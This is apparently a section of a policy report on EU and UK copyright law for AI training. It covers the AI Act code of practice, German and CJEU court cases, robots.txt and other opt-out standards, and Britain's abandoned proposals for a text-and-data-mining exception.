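Article 53 leaves a lot undecided, including how hard a developer must look for opt-outs. The AI Act therefore provided for a voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign and follow to show they are meeting their duties. Independent experts wrote it for the Commission, with comments from about a thousand participants, including AI companies, rights holders' groups, academics and civil society organisations. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final version on 10 July 2025.

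The copyright chapter has five measures. Signatories promise to:

- write a copyright policy, keep it up to date and carry it out
- use only lawfully accessible content when they crawl the web, which rules out bypassing paywalls and crawling sites that courts or public authorities in Europe have recognised as persistent infringers on a commercial scale
- identify and follow machine-readable opt-outs when they crawl
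- reduce the risk that their models produce infringing copies of training material
- name a contact for rights holders and handle their complaints

The drafts changed most on datasets that developers obtain from others. Under the first draft, signatories had to check the copyright position before signing a contract for such a dataset. By the third, they only had to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the supplier's crawlers had obeyed opt-outs, and the final version dropped the measure. This was a loss for rights holders, because developers often start from data that others have crawled. A company can follow the chapter's rules for its own crawler and still train on a copy that another crawler made.

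Other promises became firmer. The third draft committed signatories to "reasonable efforts" to avoid piracy sites and to limit memorisation that led to repeated infringing outputs. In the final version, they promise to exclude recognised piracy sites and to adopt appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards against infringing outputs. Both versions only encouraged signatories to publish a summary of their copyright policy.

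Neither rightsholders nor technology companies were content with the code. A coalition of authors', performers' and publishers' groups stated in March 2025 that having no code would be better than adopting the third draft, and in July about forty organisations called the code and the other implementing measures a betrayal of the Act's objectives. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, still objected to the third draft's duties on copyright and transparency. Google signed the final code but warned about departures from EU copyright law. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty and measures it said went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the copyright provisions an overreach. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code.

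The changes do not closely follow either side's submissions. Technology companies got rid of the requirement to check other people's datasets, which would have been expensive and retroactive. Rights holders got firmer promises about piracy and outputs, which burdened developers less because many already filtered outputs. Companies that decline to sign the code must still comply with Article 53 and show how they do so. Signing does not protect them from copyright lawsuits.

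### The summary of training data

The dispute over the template for the public summary, which the Commission published on 24 July 2025, was simpler. Rights holders wanted to know whether a developer had used their works, which would require something close to a list of works or web addresses. AI companies said that detailed lists would reveal trade secrets and that nobody could reliably work out the copyright status of billions of items. Recital 107 of the AI Act had already suggested a compromise, in which the summary would be broad in scope but not technically detailed, and would take trade secrets into account.

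Under the template, a provider describes its training data by type: public datasets, private datasets, content from its crawlers, data from users and synthetic data. It must name large public datasets. For crawled content, it lists the top 10 per cent of internet domains by the amount of material taken, while smaller companies list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. *Who Owns the Knowledge?* (Kochetkov, 2025) notes that a provider can describe private datasets in general terms without naming particular works.

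A national newspaper will probably find its website on such a list, but a photographer with a small site probably will not. Even the newspaper cannot tell which articles the developer used, or whether the developer took them before or after an opt-out. Kochetkov observes in the later study that rights holders cannot inspect a training corpus themselves and that the summary is their only routine source of information. The duty is therefore more useful to a regulator checking paperwork than to an author preparing a lawsuit.

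The template also departed from Parliament's 2023 proposal, which covered only copyrighted material but would have required developers to identify it. The final version covers all training content, so developers do not have to work out which of it is protected by copyright or tell authors.

The duties in Article 53 began to apply on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to publish their summaries. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying other parts of the AI Act but, as Kochetkov points out, not the copyright duties.

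### Two German cases

Between September 2024 and December 2025, courts in Hamburg and Munich applied the exceptions to actual copies. They reached different results, mainly because their cases concerned different stages of AI development.

#### Kneschke v LAION

Robert Kneschke is a German photographer who sells pictures through stock agencies. LAION, a non-profit association in Hamburg, compiled a free dataset of almost six billion entries, each with a link to an online image and a description of it. To build the dataset, LAION downloaded the images, including a watermarked preview of one of Kneschke's photographs, and used software to check whether each description matched its picture. It published the links and descriptions, not the images. Kneschke sued over the copy LAION made for the check. The preview came from the website of a stock agency whose terms of use prohibited automated downloading.

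The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim in September 2024. It relied on Germany's version of Article 3, the research exception, which has no opt-out. The judges reasoned that compiling a dataset could count as scientific research because researchers could later use it to gain knowledge. They also found that LAION's purpose was not commercial because it had released the dataset for free, even though AI companies could use it too.

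The judges also discussed Article 4, although they did not need it to reach that result. They treated comparing images with descriptions as mining, because it produced information about how the two correlated. They took Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act, which had left copyright law unchanged, as a sign that legislators considered Article 4 applicable to collecting training data. The court leaned towards Kneschke on the opt-out, suggesting that a reservation in ordinary language might be machine-readable if software could interpret it.

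Kneschke appealed and lost again in December 2025. The Hanseatic Higher Regional Court found that LAION could rely on Article 4 as well as the research exception. It disagreed with the lower court about the agency's terms because Kneschke had not shown that the technology available in 2021, when LAION made the copy, could reliably read and act on them. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

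Both decisions help AI developers, but neither is a ruling on generative training. LAION had copied a picture to compare it with a caption. The courts could classify that copying as mining without deciding whether a company that later trained an image generator on the same picture would also be mining.

#### GEMA v OpenAI

The Munich Regional Court came closer to addressing that question on 11 November 2025. GEMA, the German collecting society for songwriters and music publishers, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including two by Herbert Grönemeyer. OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained its models on the lyrics. Its chatbot reproduced large parts of them in response to simple prompts, even without searching the web.

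OpenAI argued that its models did not store particular texts and only reflected in their parameters what they had learned from the training data as a whole. It also argued that users were responsible for the outputs because they wrote the requests. The court rejected both arguments. It found that the lyrics were too long and complex for the outputs to match them by chance, so the model must have memorised them. Under EU law, a copy can take any form, and the judges held that lyrics spread across the model's parameters counted as a copy if a simple request could reproduce them.

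The court then accepted that the mining exception in Article 4 could cover copies that a developer makes to assemble and prepare a training corpus, because these copies are used for later analysis. A memorised copy inside the finished model is not used for such analysis. It preserves the work itself and threatens the owner's ability to exploit it, so the exception does not apply. The judges also refused to extend the exception by analogy, because legislators had not provided any payment for rights holders who lost control of their works in this way.

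The court found that a model infringes copyright if it retains a song, and that outputs reproducing the song infringe again. It did not find that training as such infringes, so the ruling is narrower than either side's public statements might suggest. A developer could respond by removing duplicates from its data and testing for memorisation, without asking for permission to train. A public chatbot's answers nevertheless gave GEMA evidence of what was in the training data, which the transparency duty had not provided. OpenAI said it disagreed with the ruling, which was open to appeal.

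The distinction between learning from works and retaining them also answers part of Stober and Dornis's objection. Under the Munich court's approach, the exception can cover analyzing expression but not storing it in a form that people can retrieve. This distinction is easier to apply to a verse of a song than to an artist's style, which copyright does not protect.

### Like Company v Google

A lawsuit by Like Company over Google's Gemini chatbot gave the Court of Justice its first chance to decide these questions for the whole EU. The Budapest Regional Court referred the case on 3 April 2025, according to Stephenson Harwood's *CJEU to rule on AI and copyright in a landmark case*.

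Like Company runs several websites, including one about Lake Balaton in Hungary. Its articles are free to read, and it earns money from advertising. In July 2023 the Balaton site reported that a Hungarian singer, Kozsó, wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. A user later asked Google's chatbot to summarise the article. The summary was Like Company's best example of Google copying its journalism, but the chatbot had made up part of it. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the summary described a 25-metre pool and critics' objections, neither of which was in the article.

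The company relies on the press publishers' right in Article 15 of the 2019 directive, which lets publishers control the online use of their publications by internet services. It does not claim copyright in the articles. The Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice four questions. Two were about training: whether learning linguistic patterns involves copying and, if so, whether Article 4 permits it. The other two were about the chatbot's answers.

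#### Why the training questions may go unanswered

Advocates General give the Court of Justice independent advice before it rules. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the judges to declare the two training questions inadmissible. There was no evidence that Google had used Like Company's articles to train its models. The Court reports that, in his view, training is not an "online use" of a press publication, so Article 15 would not apply even if Google had used the articles. The answers could not affect the outcome of the case, and the Court does not normally rule on hypothetical questions.

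Szpunar discussed training anyway to assist the judges, but warned that he might refine some of his views on the hypothetical matters in future cases. He found that training involves copying protected works, so developers in the EU need the exception. He concluded from the wording, context and purpose of Article 4 that the exception covers training in principle.

Developers must meet two conditions. The first is lawful access, which according to Cornelißen rules out obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries and the circumvention of technical protection. The second is respecting opt-outs. Szpunar accepted that websites can opt out through the file that lists pages crawlers should avoid, or through Google's own control for AI training. He thought that even a reservation in a site's terms could suffice if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. This view is closer to the Hamburg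 Regional Court's suggestion than to the appeal court's decision, though the appeal court was judging the technology of 2021. He pointed to the training summary under the AI Act as a way to check whether developers comply.

Szpunar's treatment of the three-step test bears on whether a growing licensing market could undermine the exception. Schrepel (2026) reports in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* that Szpunar accepted that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue, but found no conflict with the normal exploitation of works and no unreasonable harm to rights holders. If the judges agreed, showing that some developers pay for licences would not be enough to prove that others must. Szpunar also observed that licensing works individually would involve considerable transaction costs, and that copyright does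 not protect anyone against competition as such.

That reasoning would defeat much of the argument from substitution. An illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator is harmed by competition, but not necessarily by copying that the exception does not permit. Rights holders reply that the generator can compete only because its developer copied the illustrator's pictures. Szpunar's approach gives them the opt-out as the remedy, so its fairness depends heavily on whether opting out works.

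#### When a chatbot's answer infringes

Szpunar was stricter about retrieval, in which a chatbot fetches current web pages to answer a question. He considered this an online use that can fall under the publishers' right. That right protects the investment in producing a publication but does not give the publisher a monopoly on the news.

He proposed that retrieval and reuse can amount to an unlawful copy when the chatbot reaches the article unlawfully, for example by getting round a paywall or an effective technical block on automated copying. They can also do so when the answer recognisably reuses the article's form of expression to the point where the user no longer needs to read the original. A close retelling might therefore be unlawful even if the words are changed, though a list of the facts would be lawful. Where a chatbot's answers systematically reproduce an article's expression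 in this way, the provider generally also infringes the publisher's right to decide whether to make the article available to the public.

The company behind the chatbot is responsible for such use if it is inherent in the company's business model, or if the company has not taken adequate measures to counter it credibly and effectively. Google had argued that publishers who leave their articles open to everyone implicitly consent to this use. Szpunar disagreed, partly because blocking the relevant crawlers could affect how a website appears in search results.

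Like Company may still lose. Rijo reports that the dolphin example does not appear to meet the test, and Schrepel notes that Szpunar thought Google seemed to have taken appropriate measures. The Hungarian court would have to decide that on the facts.

Both sides could cite parts of the opinion in their favour. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) led with the risk to the chatbot, while a Google spokesperson quoted in AFP's *IA* (2026) emphasised that EU law permits training on publicly accessible information. That summary omits the opt-out, although Google also told AFP that publishers can object to the use of their content.

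#### What happens next

The opinion does not bind the judges, who began deliberating after it was published. AFP reports that the Court usually follows such advice and that a judgment was expected within about six months. The Court had not ruled by early December 2026.

If the judges follow Szpunar completely, they will not answer the training questions. His view that Article 4 covers training would then remain advice, though national courts would probably give it considerable weight. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* had warned that an ambiguous description of a fast-moving technology could prevent society from benefiting from AI. Declining to rule would avoid that mistake, but companies and rights holders would have to wait for another case, perhaps one from Germany, to learn whether the general practice of training is lawful.

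### Calls for a new law

Parliament has been unwilling to leave the matter to the courts. In a 2025 study for Parliament, Nicola Lucchi called for harmonised opt-outs and fair licensing, according to Kochetkov's summary. Lucchi also found that the mining exception was not designed for the expressive and synthetic character of generative training.

Voss then led Parliament's own report on generative AI and copyright, which Parliament adopted as a resolution in March 2026. The resolution called for EU copyright law to apply to every generative model on the EU market, wherever its developer trained it. It also called for developers to itemise the protected works they had used and for rights holders to be paid. Parliament proposed letting courts presume that a developer had used a work if the developer had not met its transparency duties. This would address the weakness of the training summary,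 because developers could no longer benefit from keeping their data secret.

The resolution is not binding, and Parliament cannot introduce legislation, only ask the Commission to do so. Article 30 of the 2019 directive requires the Commission to review the directive no sooner than 7 June 2026 and report its main findings to Parliament, the Council and an advisory committee. The article does not list questions about AI or require the Commission to propose amendments.

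The review could have quite different outcomes for Article 4. The Commission could leave the exception unchanged and improve the machine-readable signals for opting out, on which it consulted between December 2025 and January 2026. It could recommend keeping the exception but requiring payment, which would make it more like a statutory licence. Or it could propose excluding generative training from the exception, as Poland once intended, and requiring licences for it.

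The third change would be much harder now than in 2019. Developers have built products on the broad reading, the AI Act's duties refer to the opt-out, and companies have signed a code that depends on it. Legislators would have to agree to withdraw a permission that companies already use, through a process that took more than two and a half years for the directive.

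## Why the right to opt out has been hard to use

The compromise in Article 4 depends on a signal that rights holders can send and crawlers can read, but legislators did not choose one. De Champris (2026), in *Copyright & AI*, a post for a blog of the technology trade association CCIA, defends the broad wording as a deliberate way to let markets and experts develop the tools. The broad wording also postponed an argument about who bears the burden. A photographer can add a sentence to a website for free, but a developer may have to find and interpret such sentences across billions of pages. The photographer may have no way to send a signal that crawlers can read easily.

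### How a crawler reads robots.txt

The most widely used opt-out tool is robots.txt, a text file that website operators have used since the 1990s to tell search engines which pages to skip. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works under the current standard. The operator writes groups of rules, each addressed to one or more crawlers by name. Before collecting pages, a compliant crawler requests the file and looks for a group with its own name. If it finds one, it follows that group and ignores the general group for all other crawlers. The most specific rule for a page applies, and if a rule allowing access and a rule blocking it are equally specific, the crawler may read the page. If the site has no robots.txt file, the crawler may read everything.

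AI companies now use different names for different uses of web pages. OpenAI collects training data with GPTBot, indexes pages for search with OAI-SearchBot and fetches pages at a user's request with ChatGPT-User. Google-Extended is a label, not a crawler. A site that disallows it refuses some uses by Google's generative models, but Google's ordinary crawler can still crawl the site.

Nothing in this process blocks a crawler, and under the standard, the rules "are not a form of access authorization". Website operators can name only the crawlers they have heard of. They can exclude all the others with a general rule, but then they have to list every search engine they want to admit.

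A robots.txt file applies only to the website that hosts it, so an illustrator cannot use one to protect a picture that a customer has posted elsewhere. Blocking GPTBot today does not remove a newspaper's articles from datasets compiled last year. Printed books have no robots.txt file. The directive lets rights holders reserve their rights in offline works in other ways, such as by contract or public declaration, but a developer who obtains a scanned copy from someone else may never see the notice.

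### Metadata and registries

Some alternatives attach the refusal to the page or the work. French publishers developed the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep), which puts a reservation in a file on the server, in the page's code or in the technical information sent with the page. They designed it before generative AI became widespread, so it reserves all mining and cannot reserve AI training alone. Other systems write the refusal into an image file's metadata, where it can travel with copies, but a crawler cannot detect the refusal once the metadata is removed. De Champris objects that people can alter this metadata, that websites routinely strip it out, and that it does not reliably show who owns the work.

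A registry could avoid some of these problems by listing works in one place. The American company Spawning ran one called Do Not Train, but Keller (2026) reports in *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies* that it closed after the company apparently ceased operations in summer 2025.

| Tool | Can it refuse training but allow other mining? | Does it cover copies elsewhere? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
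| robots.txt | Partly, by naming training crawlers | No | Operators must know each crawler's name |
| TDMRep | No | No | One reservation covers all mining |
| Image metadata | Yes, in some systems | Yes, while it stays in the file | Websites often remove it |
| Terms of service | Yes | No | Courts may not treat them as machine-readable |
| Registry | Yes, if designed to | Yes, if developers can recognise the work | Someone has to run it and developers have to check it |

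### Whether a written sentence is machine-readable

Terms of service can express a refusal more precisely than any of these tools, and website owners can write them without technical knowledge. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* (2025) describes how courts have disagreed about whether they are a valid way to opt out. In late 2024, an Amsterdam court held that the directive does not require a particular standard, but that automated systems must in practice be able to detect and process the reservation. In October 2025, a Danish court accepted that a ban on scraping in a website's public data policy could be enough, though neither case was about AI training.

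The Hamburg courts disagreed in a similar way over the stock agency's terms in Kneschke's case against LAION. The lower court suggested that ordinary language could be machine-readable but, as *Landmark Court Decision in the EU* notes, did not finally decide the point. The appeal court set a stricter test: software had to be able to interpret the reservation well enough to exclude the work automatically. The agency's terms did not mention text and data mining, so a program would have had to infer that they prohibited it.

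The appeal court was judging the technology of 2021, so *LAION Round 2* doubts that a court would reach the same result for copying in 2025, when language models could interpret such terms. The same terms may therefore have failed to stop one crawl but work against a later one. ECIJA's *Germany* (2026) adds that the rights holder has to prove that the reservation was machine-readable at the time. That is hard for a photographer, since AI developers are likely to know much more about what their software could read in a given year.

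The appeal court did help photographers on another point, finding that an agency's opt-out generally counts as the photographer's own, according to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted*. The court did not have to decide what happens if the two disagree, for example if only the photographer wants to opt out. By mid-2026 the case was pending at Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to the case summary *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*.

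### A newspaper that wants readers but not AI answers

Suppose a regional newspaper wants to appear in search results, but does not want developers to train on its articles or chatbots to answer questions with them. It can refuse training by several large developers with a short addition to robots.txt:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
User-agent: CCBot
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /
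```

CCBot is Common Crawl's crawler, so this also keeps the articles out of that organisation's future collections if the crawler complies.

It is harder for the newspaper to keep its articles out of AI answers. It can block OpenAI's and Anthropic's search crawlers, but it would lose any readers those chatbots would have sent. Google, however, uses the same crawlers for ordinary search and for its chatbot. Keller reported in January 2026 that the dominant search provider offered no way to refuse AI summaries without leaving its search index.

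The newspaper may lose readers whatever it does. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a protocol for consent and payment, cites a Pew Research Center study of 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result in 8 per cent of visits when an AI summary appeared and in 15 per cent when none did. They clicked a source cited in the summary in only 1 per cent of visits with a summary. Pew did not claim that the summaries caused the difference, and summaries may appear more often for questions that need no further reading.

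#### Points 227 and 235 of the Like Company opinion

Advocate General Szpunar recognised this problem when he rejected Google's argument about implied consent. At point 227 he observed that Google's bots serve both purposes, and that blocking them "may affect the display of the website concerned in search engines". Yet at point 235 he wrote that his reading of the law left publishers in "a strong bargaining position" because chatbots need press articles to answer questions about the news accurately.

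Schrepel argues that point 227 undermines point 235. Bargaining power depends on how much each side loses by walking away. A publisher that blocks Google's crawler may disappear from the search engine that brings it most of its readers, while a chatbot can replace one publisher's content with another's. Schrepel also points out that the opinion cites none of the five competition authorities that have examined dealings between publishers and Google since 2020. It also does not mention the European Commission's investigation of the same conduct, which had begun eleven months earlier.

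The criticism is persuasive when Google is dealing with a regional newspaper, but it applies less well to other AI companies and publishers. An AI company without a large search engine cannot threaten a publisher's search traffic in the same way, and a newspaper with exclusive reporting is harder to replace. Publishers could also bargain by threatening to sue over answers that recognisably reproduce their articles. Szpunar's reading would allow such lawsuits even if the publishers had blocked nothing.

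### Attempts to agree on a standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, approved a working group in January 2025 to define a common vocabulary for such preferences. The group was supposed to finish by August 2025, when the AI Act's duty to respect opt-outs began to apply. Keller, who co-edits the draft vocabulary, describes three disputes that prevented it from doing so.

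Publishers wanted an opt-out category for the use of their work in AI answers. AI developers opposed it, and public-interest groups feared that it would give website owners more control over published information than copyright does. Publishers also wanted to stay in search results while refusing AI uses of their work. Developers with search engines replied that they could not offer this because search now depends so heavily on AI.

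The third dispute was about a general category covering all text and data mining, which critics thought would restrict too many legitimate uses. Supporters answered that generative AI had arrived before most rights holders knew they had something to refuse, and that a list of specific uses would leave them exposed to the next technology too. A broad opt-out can block uses that the owner would have welcomed, but narrowing it can make it obsolete when the technology changes.

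By the end of 2025 the chairs had cut the draft to two categories. According to the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes*, participants were still debating whether a translated excerpt counted as search and whether a website's terms of use should override its machine-readable preferences. Publishers' representatives again pressed for a category covering AI answers, citing harm from chatbots that misattributed content or combined recipes into "Frankenstein" dishes.

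The August 2026 draft, Keller and Thomson's *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, still had only two categories, one for training generative models and one for search. The newspaper in the example would write "train-ai=n, search=y". The draft's search category does not cover generating summaries, so the newspaper would not be giving Google permission to summarise its articles. It would not be refusing permission either, because the draft has no label for that. The draft includes a warning that it does not reflect consensus, and it lets recipients decide whether to follow a preference.

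Companies moved faster. In September 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, introduced Content Signals, an extension of robots.txt with separate labels for search, AI answers and training. The newspaper could use it to express exactly what it wants, but this would work only if Google complied. A group supported mainly by American publishers released Really Simple Licensing, which adds payment terms. Keller warns that such systems favour organisations that can manage licences and payments, and turn infrastructure companies into gatekeepers. Unlike a standards body, Cloudflare can also enforce a refusal by blocking crawlers on its own network.

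#### The European Commission's list

The Commission has tried to settle which opt-out tools developers must recognise. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice promise to follow robots.txt and other protocols that standards bodies adopt or that stakeholders generally agree on at EU level. The Commission opened a consultation on these other protocols in December 2025. It planned to publish an agreed list and review it at least every two years, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*.

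The consultation relied on an EU study from May 2025. Keller notes that the consultation included tools that had since closed, such as Spawning's registry, but not Content Signals or Really Simple Licensing, which appeared after the study. The study was only a few months old, so a list that the Commission reviews every two years could become much more outdated.

Stakeholders disagreed at the first workshop in June 2026, and the Commission postponed the second. De Champris complains that technology trade associations were excluded, and argues that none of the seven tools under discussion is fit for purpose. *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?*, from the picture agency association CEPIC, reports strong disagreement among rights holders too. Picture agencies and newspapers have different needs, because a newspaper controls the site where most people read its articles, while a picture agency's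 customers publish its images all over the web. In October 2026, Creative Commons' *Key Issues* still listed the lack of an agreed standard among the main problems with Article 4.

### How many sites opt out, and whether crawlers comply

The share of sites that opt out depends heavily on the kind of site. Mehri and colleagues drew a random sample of 600 software and financial technology companies from the directory of Y Combinator, an American start-up investor, and could determine the rules for 569 of them on 7 October 2026. Of these sites, 18 (3.2 per cent) blocked an AI training crawler and 3 blocked an AI search crawler. Most of the 102 sites that named at least one AI crawler in their rules let those crawlers read the main pages. These companies want customers to find them. The researchers run a business that measures visibility in AI answers.

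Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) found in *Is Misinformation More Open?* that 60 per cent of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9 per cent of misinformation sites. If crawlers obey these restrictions, opt-outs may therefore remove more reliable journalism than misinformation from training data.

Counting sites can also understate the effect on developers. Longpre and colleagues audited the websites behind widely used training datasets. According to *terms.txt*, there were almost no restrictions on AI crawlers in April 2023, but a year later they covered more than 5 per cent of the text in those datasets and over a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

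Opt-out rates don't show how many site owners consent to mining. In Mehri and colleagues' sample, 467 sites did not name any AI crawler, and their owners may have been happy to allow mining, indifferent, or unaware that they could opt out. Article 4 treats all of these owners the same unless they have reserved their rights in another way.

Evidence on compliance is mixed. Kim and colleagues varied the robots.txt files on their own servers and recorded how 130 self-identified bots behaved over 40 days. Compliance differed by type of bot and fell as the rules became stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. Some apparent violations came from impostors using another crawler's name. *Is Misinformation More Open?* cites research finding that the major AI crawlers generally respect robots.txt. Both findings can be true, because a company's training crawler may follow the file more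 closely than its search crawler does. Neither study provides much evidence about scrapers that pretend to be ordinary visitors, which rights holders have the most reason to worry about.

### Who has to do the work

Biga argues that a well-designed opt-out greatly reduces transaction costs, because developers need to deal only with the owners who object. Such an opt-out requires reservations that software can read and whose validity is in little doubt. De Champris also favours standardisation, preferably through the IETF and by improving established protocols such as robots.txt. Their case is strongest for large publishers, which control their own websites and employ people who can maintain the files.

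The right to opt out is weaker for individuals. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists and found strong demand for tools like robots.txt, but many did not know about them or could not change the settings of the sites that hosted their work. A better standard would not help an artist whose website provider does not let customers edit robots.txt. Kochetkov similarly argues that researchers are less able than large rights holders to enforce their rights.

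Creative Commons proposes an EU registry of opt-outs alongside a common standard. Artists could register each work once, even without a website, and developers could check one list instead of several competing signals. But someone would have to verify that people owned the pictures they registered, and developers would need software that could recognise cropped or altered copies. A public registry would shift some of the burden from artists to developers and taxpayers, so its design would involve political as well as technical decisions.

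## How Britain twice proposed and dropped a commercial exception

Britain left the EU before the deadline for adopting Article 4 and chose not to copy it, so companies there still needed a licence to mine works commercially. The Conservative government announced a commercial exception without an opt-out in June 2022 and withdrew it seven months later. The Labour government proposed one with an opt-out in December 2024 and dropped it as its preferred option in March 2026. Neither plan became a bill, although Labour's led to a month of exchanges between the two Houses of Parliament over a bill on other subjects.

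### The Conservative plan and the failed code

The Intellectual Property Office consulted on AI, copyright and patents from 29 October 2021 to 7 January 2022. It asked whether to leave the law on mining alone, improve licensing, extend section 29A to commercial research, or create a general exception with or without an opt-out. It received 88 responses. Rights holders mostly wanted better licensing or no change, while technology companies and researchers mostly wanted a wider exception.

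On 28 June 2022 the government chose the most permissive option. Anyone with lawful access to a work could have mined it for any purpose. Rights holders could still have charged for access, but they could not have opted out or used a contract to prevent mining. Ministers hoped the change would attract AI companies and researchers to Britain.

Music, publishing and other creative businesses campaigned against the plan over the following months, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. In January 2023 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called the plan misguided. It told the Intellectual Property Office to pause the plan, assess its effect on the creative industries and, if the effect was harmful, consider alternatives such as the EU's approach. Two weeks later the science minister, George Freeman, told MPs that the government would not proceed with the plan. The government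 had not published the assessment the committee wanted.

The government then tried to get AI companies and rights holders to agree. In March 2023, responding to a review by its chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, it promised a code of practice by the summer. An AI company that committed to the code could expect rights holders to offer it a reasonable licence, and the government said it might legislate if the talks failed. The two sides met in a working group, but in February 2024 the government announced that they would not be able to agree on an effective code. The government lost the general election that July without having legislated.

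Both sides had reasons to hold out. The law already required licences from rights holders, and the largest developers trained their models abroad, so a promise about copying in Britain mattered little to them. The threat of legislation would have put more pressure on both sides if either had known whom it would favour.

### Labour's consultation and the campaign against it

The new Labour government opened its own consultation on 17 December 2024 and closed it on 25 February 2025. It set out four options:

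- leave the law unchanged
- require licences in all cases
- create a broad exception with no opt-out
- create a broad exception with an opt-out, supported by transparency measures

The government preferred the last of these, which resembled Article 4 of the EU directive. It said rights holders should control and be paid for the use of their work, developers should have easy and lawful access to large amounts of material, and both should be able to understand the rules. It also said it would not go ahead unless confident the exception would achieve those aims.

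In January 2025, while the consultation was still open, the government published an AI action plan it had commissioned from the technology investor Matt Clifford. The plan recommended making Britain's text and data mining rules at least as competitive as the EU's. Opponents took this as a sign that ministers had already decided.

Squire Patton Boggs' *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the opposition as "a well-coordinated campaign" by many high-profile rights holders. On the last day of the consultation, national and regional newspapers carried the same front-page message, and more than 1,000 musicians released an album of recordings of empty studios. In May more than 400 artists, writers and creative businesses, including Elton John and Paul McCartney, signed a letter to the prime minister. Several organisations also gave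 their supporters template responses to send to the government.

Technology companies also lobbied, mainly through written submissions, trade associations and meetings. OpenAI, for example, told the government that fair use had helped it invest in the United States, and that British law would need to offer similar certainty before AI businesses committed billions of pounds.

### Baroness Kidron's amendments

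The campaigners' best opportunity to change the law was the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which mostly covered matters such as digital identity and customer data sharing. The House of Lords, the unelected second chamber, can amend a bill and return it to the elected House of Commons, but it usually gives way if the Commons insists. No party has a majority in the Lords, and many of its members are independents.

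One of these independents, the film director Beeban Kidron, led amendments to make AI developers reveal how they had used copyrighted works. Her first version would also have required developers to follow British copyright law if they sold their models in Britain, wherever they had trained them. The Lords passed it in January 2025 by 145 votes to 126. The Commons, where Labour had a large majority, removed it. Peers then passed new versions four times between 12 May and 4 June, once by 289 votes to 118, and MPs rejected every one. Ministers argued that Parliament should not settle one part of the question before the government had studied the consultation responses. They also relied on the Commons' control of public spending, because enforcing the duty would cost money.

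In these votes, Kidron's supporters tried and failed to add a transparency duty to the existing law. None of the votes was on the opt-out. Peers let the bill through in June, having obtained reporting duties and a shorter deadline for meeting them.

Section 135 of the resulting Act required an economic impact assessment of all four options, including their effects on individuals and small businesses. Section 136 required a report with proposals on five subjects:

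- technical standards for controlling the use of works
- developers' access to data
- disclosure of training material
- licensing
- enforcement

The report also had to consider models that developers had trained abroad. The government had nine months from 19 June 2025, when the Act passed, to publish it (Wilkins, 2026, *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*). Section 137 also required the government to publish a progress statement in the meantime. These sections did not oblige ministers to change copyright law or even to choose an option, but the government could no longer quietly drop the subject, as its predecessor had done after the talks on a code failed.

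### What 11,520 responses can tell us

About 80 officials read the responses, because the government had promised that people would do so without using AI. The first figures appeared that December in *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025), published jointly by the technology and culture departments (DSIT and DCMS). They covered only the 10,112 or so people and organisations that had used the online form. In its March 2026 report, the government added the preferences it could identify in 1,410 emails.

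| Preferred option | Online responses | Online and email responses |
|---|---|---|
| Require licences in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| Leave the law unchanged | 7% | 10% |
| Exception with an opt-out | 3% | 3% |
| Exception without an opt-out | 0.5% | "Very low" |
| No preference stated | 1.5% | Not given |

If the second set of percentages refers to all 11,520 responses, roughly 430 emails supported licences in all cases, a similar number supported the existing law, and most of the others stated no preference. The fall from 88 to 81 per cent therefore does not show that people who sent emails wanted an exception. The choice between the two most popular options was rather artificial, because many people who asked for stronger copyright were content with the law as it stood and wanted help enforcing it, especially through transparency. Few wanted to narrow the existing exceptions. Adding the two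 options together is more informative, and shows that 95 per cent of online responses and 91 per cent of all responses opposed any new exception.

#### The effect of the template letters

More than 3,000 responses used template letters or template survey answers, and officials described this as just under a third of the total. One popular template said the opt-out "would disproportionately harm small creators", who were the least likely to use it. The government counted each of these responses separately.

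The templates enlarged the majority but did not create it. Even if a third of the responses had been templates, all supporting licences in all cases, and officials had discarded them, more than 70 per cent of the remaining responses would still have supported that option, and fewer than 5 per cent the opt-out. People who send a template may also feel as strongly as those who write a letter, but officials learn no more about whether an argument is correct from 3,000 copies than from one.

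#### Who did not respond

Most responses came from creators, rights holders and others in the creative industries. Fewer came from technology companies, and the government warned that those from researchers, cultural heritage organisations and other users of AI might not reflect all the sectors that use it. An accountancy firm that would save a little money if AI tools became cheaper has hardly any reason to answer a long questionnaire about copyright, unlike an illustrator who fears losing commissions, and companies that do not yet exist cannot respond.

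Counting responses also doesn't account for how many people or companies each respondent represents. A trade association with thousands of members can count as one response, the same as a single photographer. This affects both sides, since techUK and the Startup Coalition represent many technology companies, and UK Music and the Publishers Association represent much of their industries.

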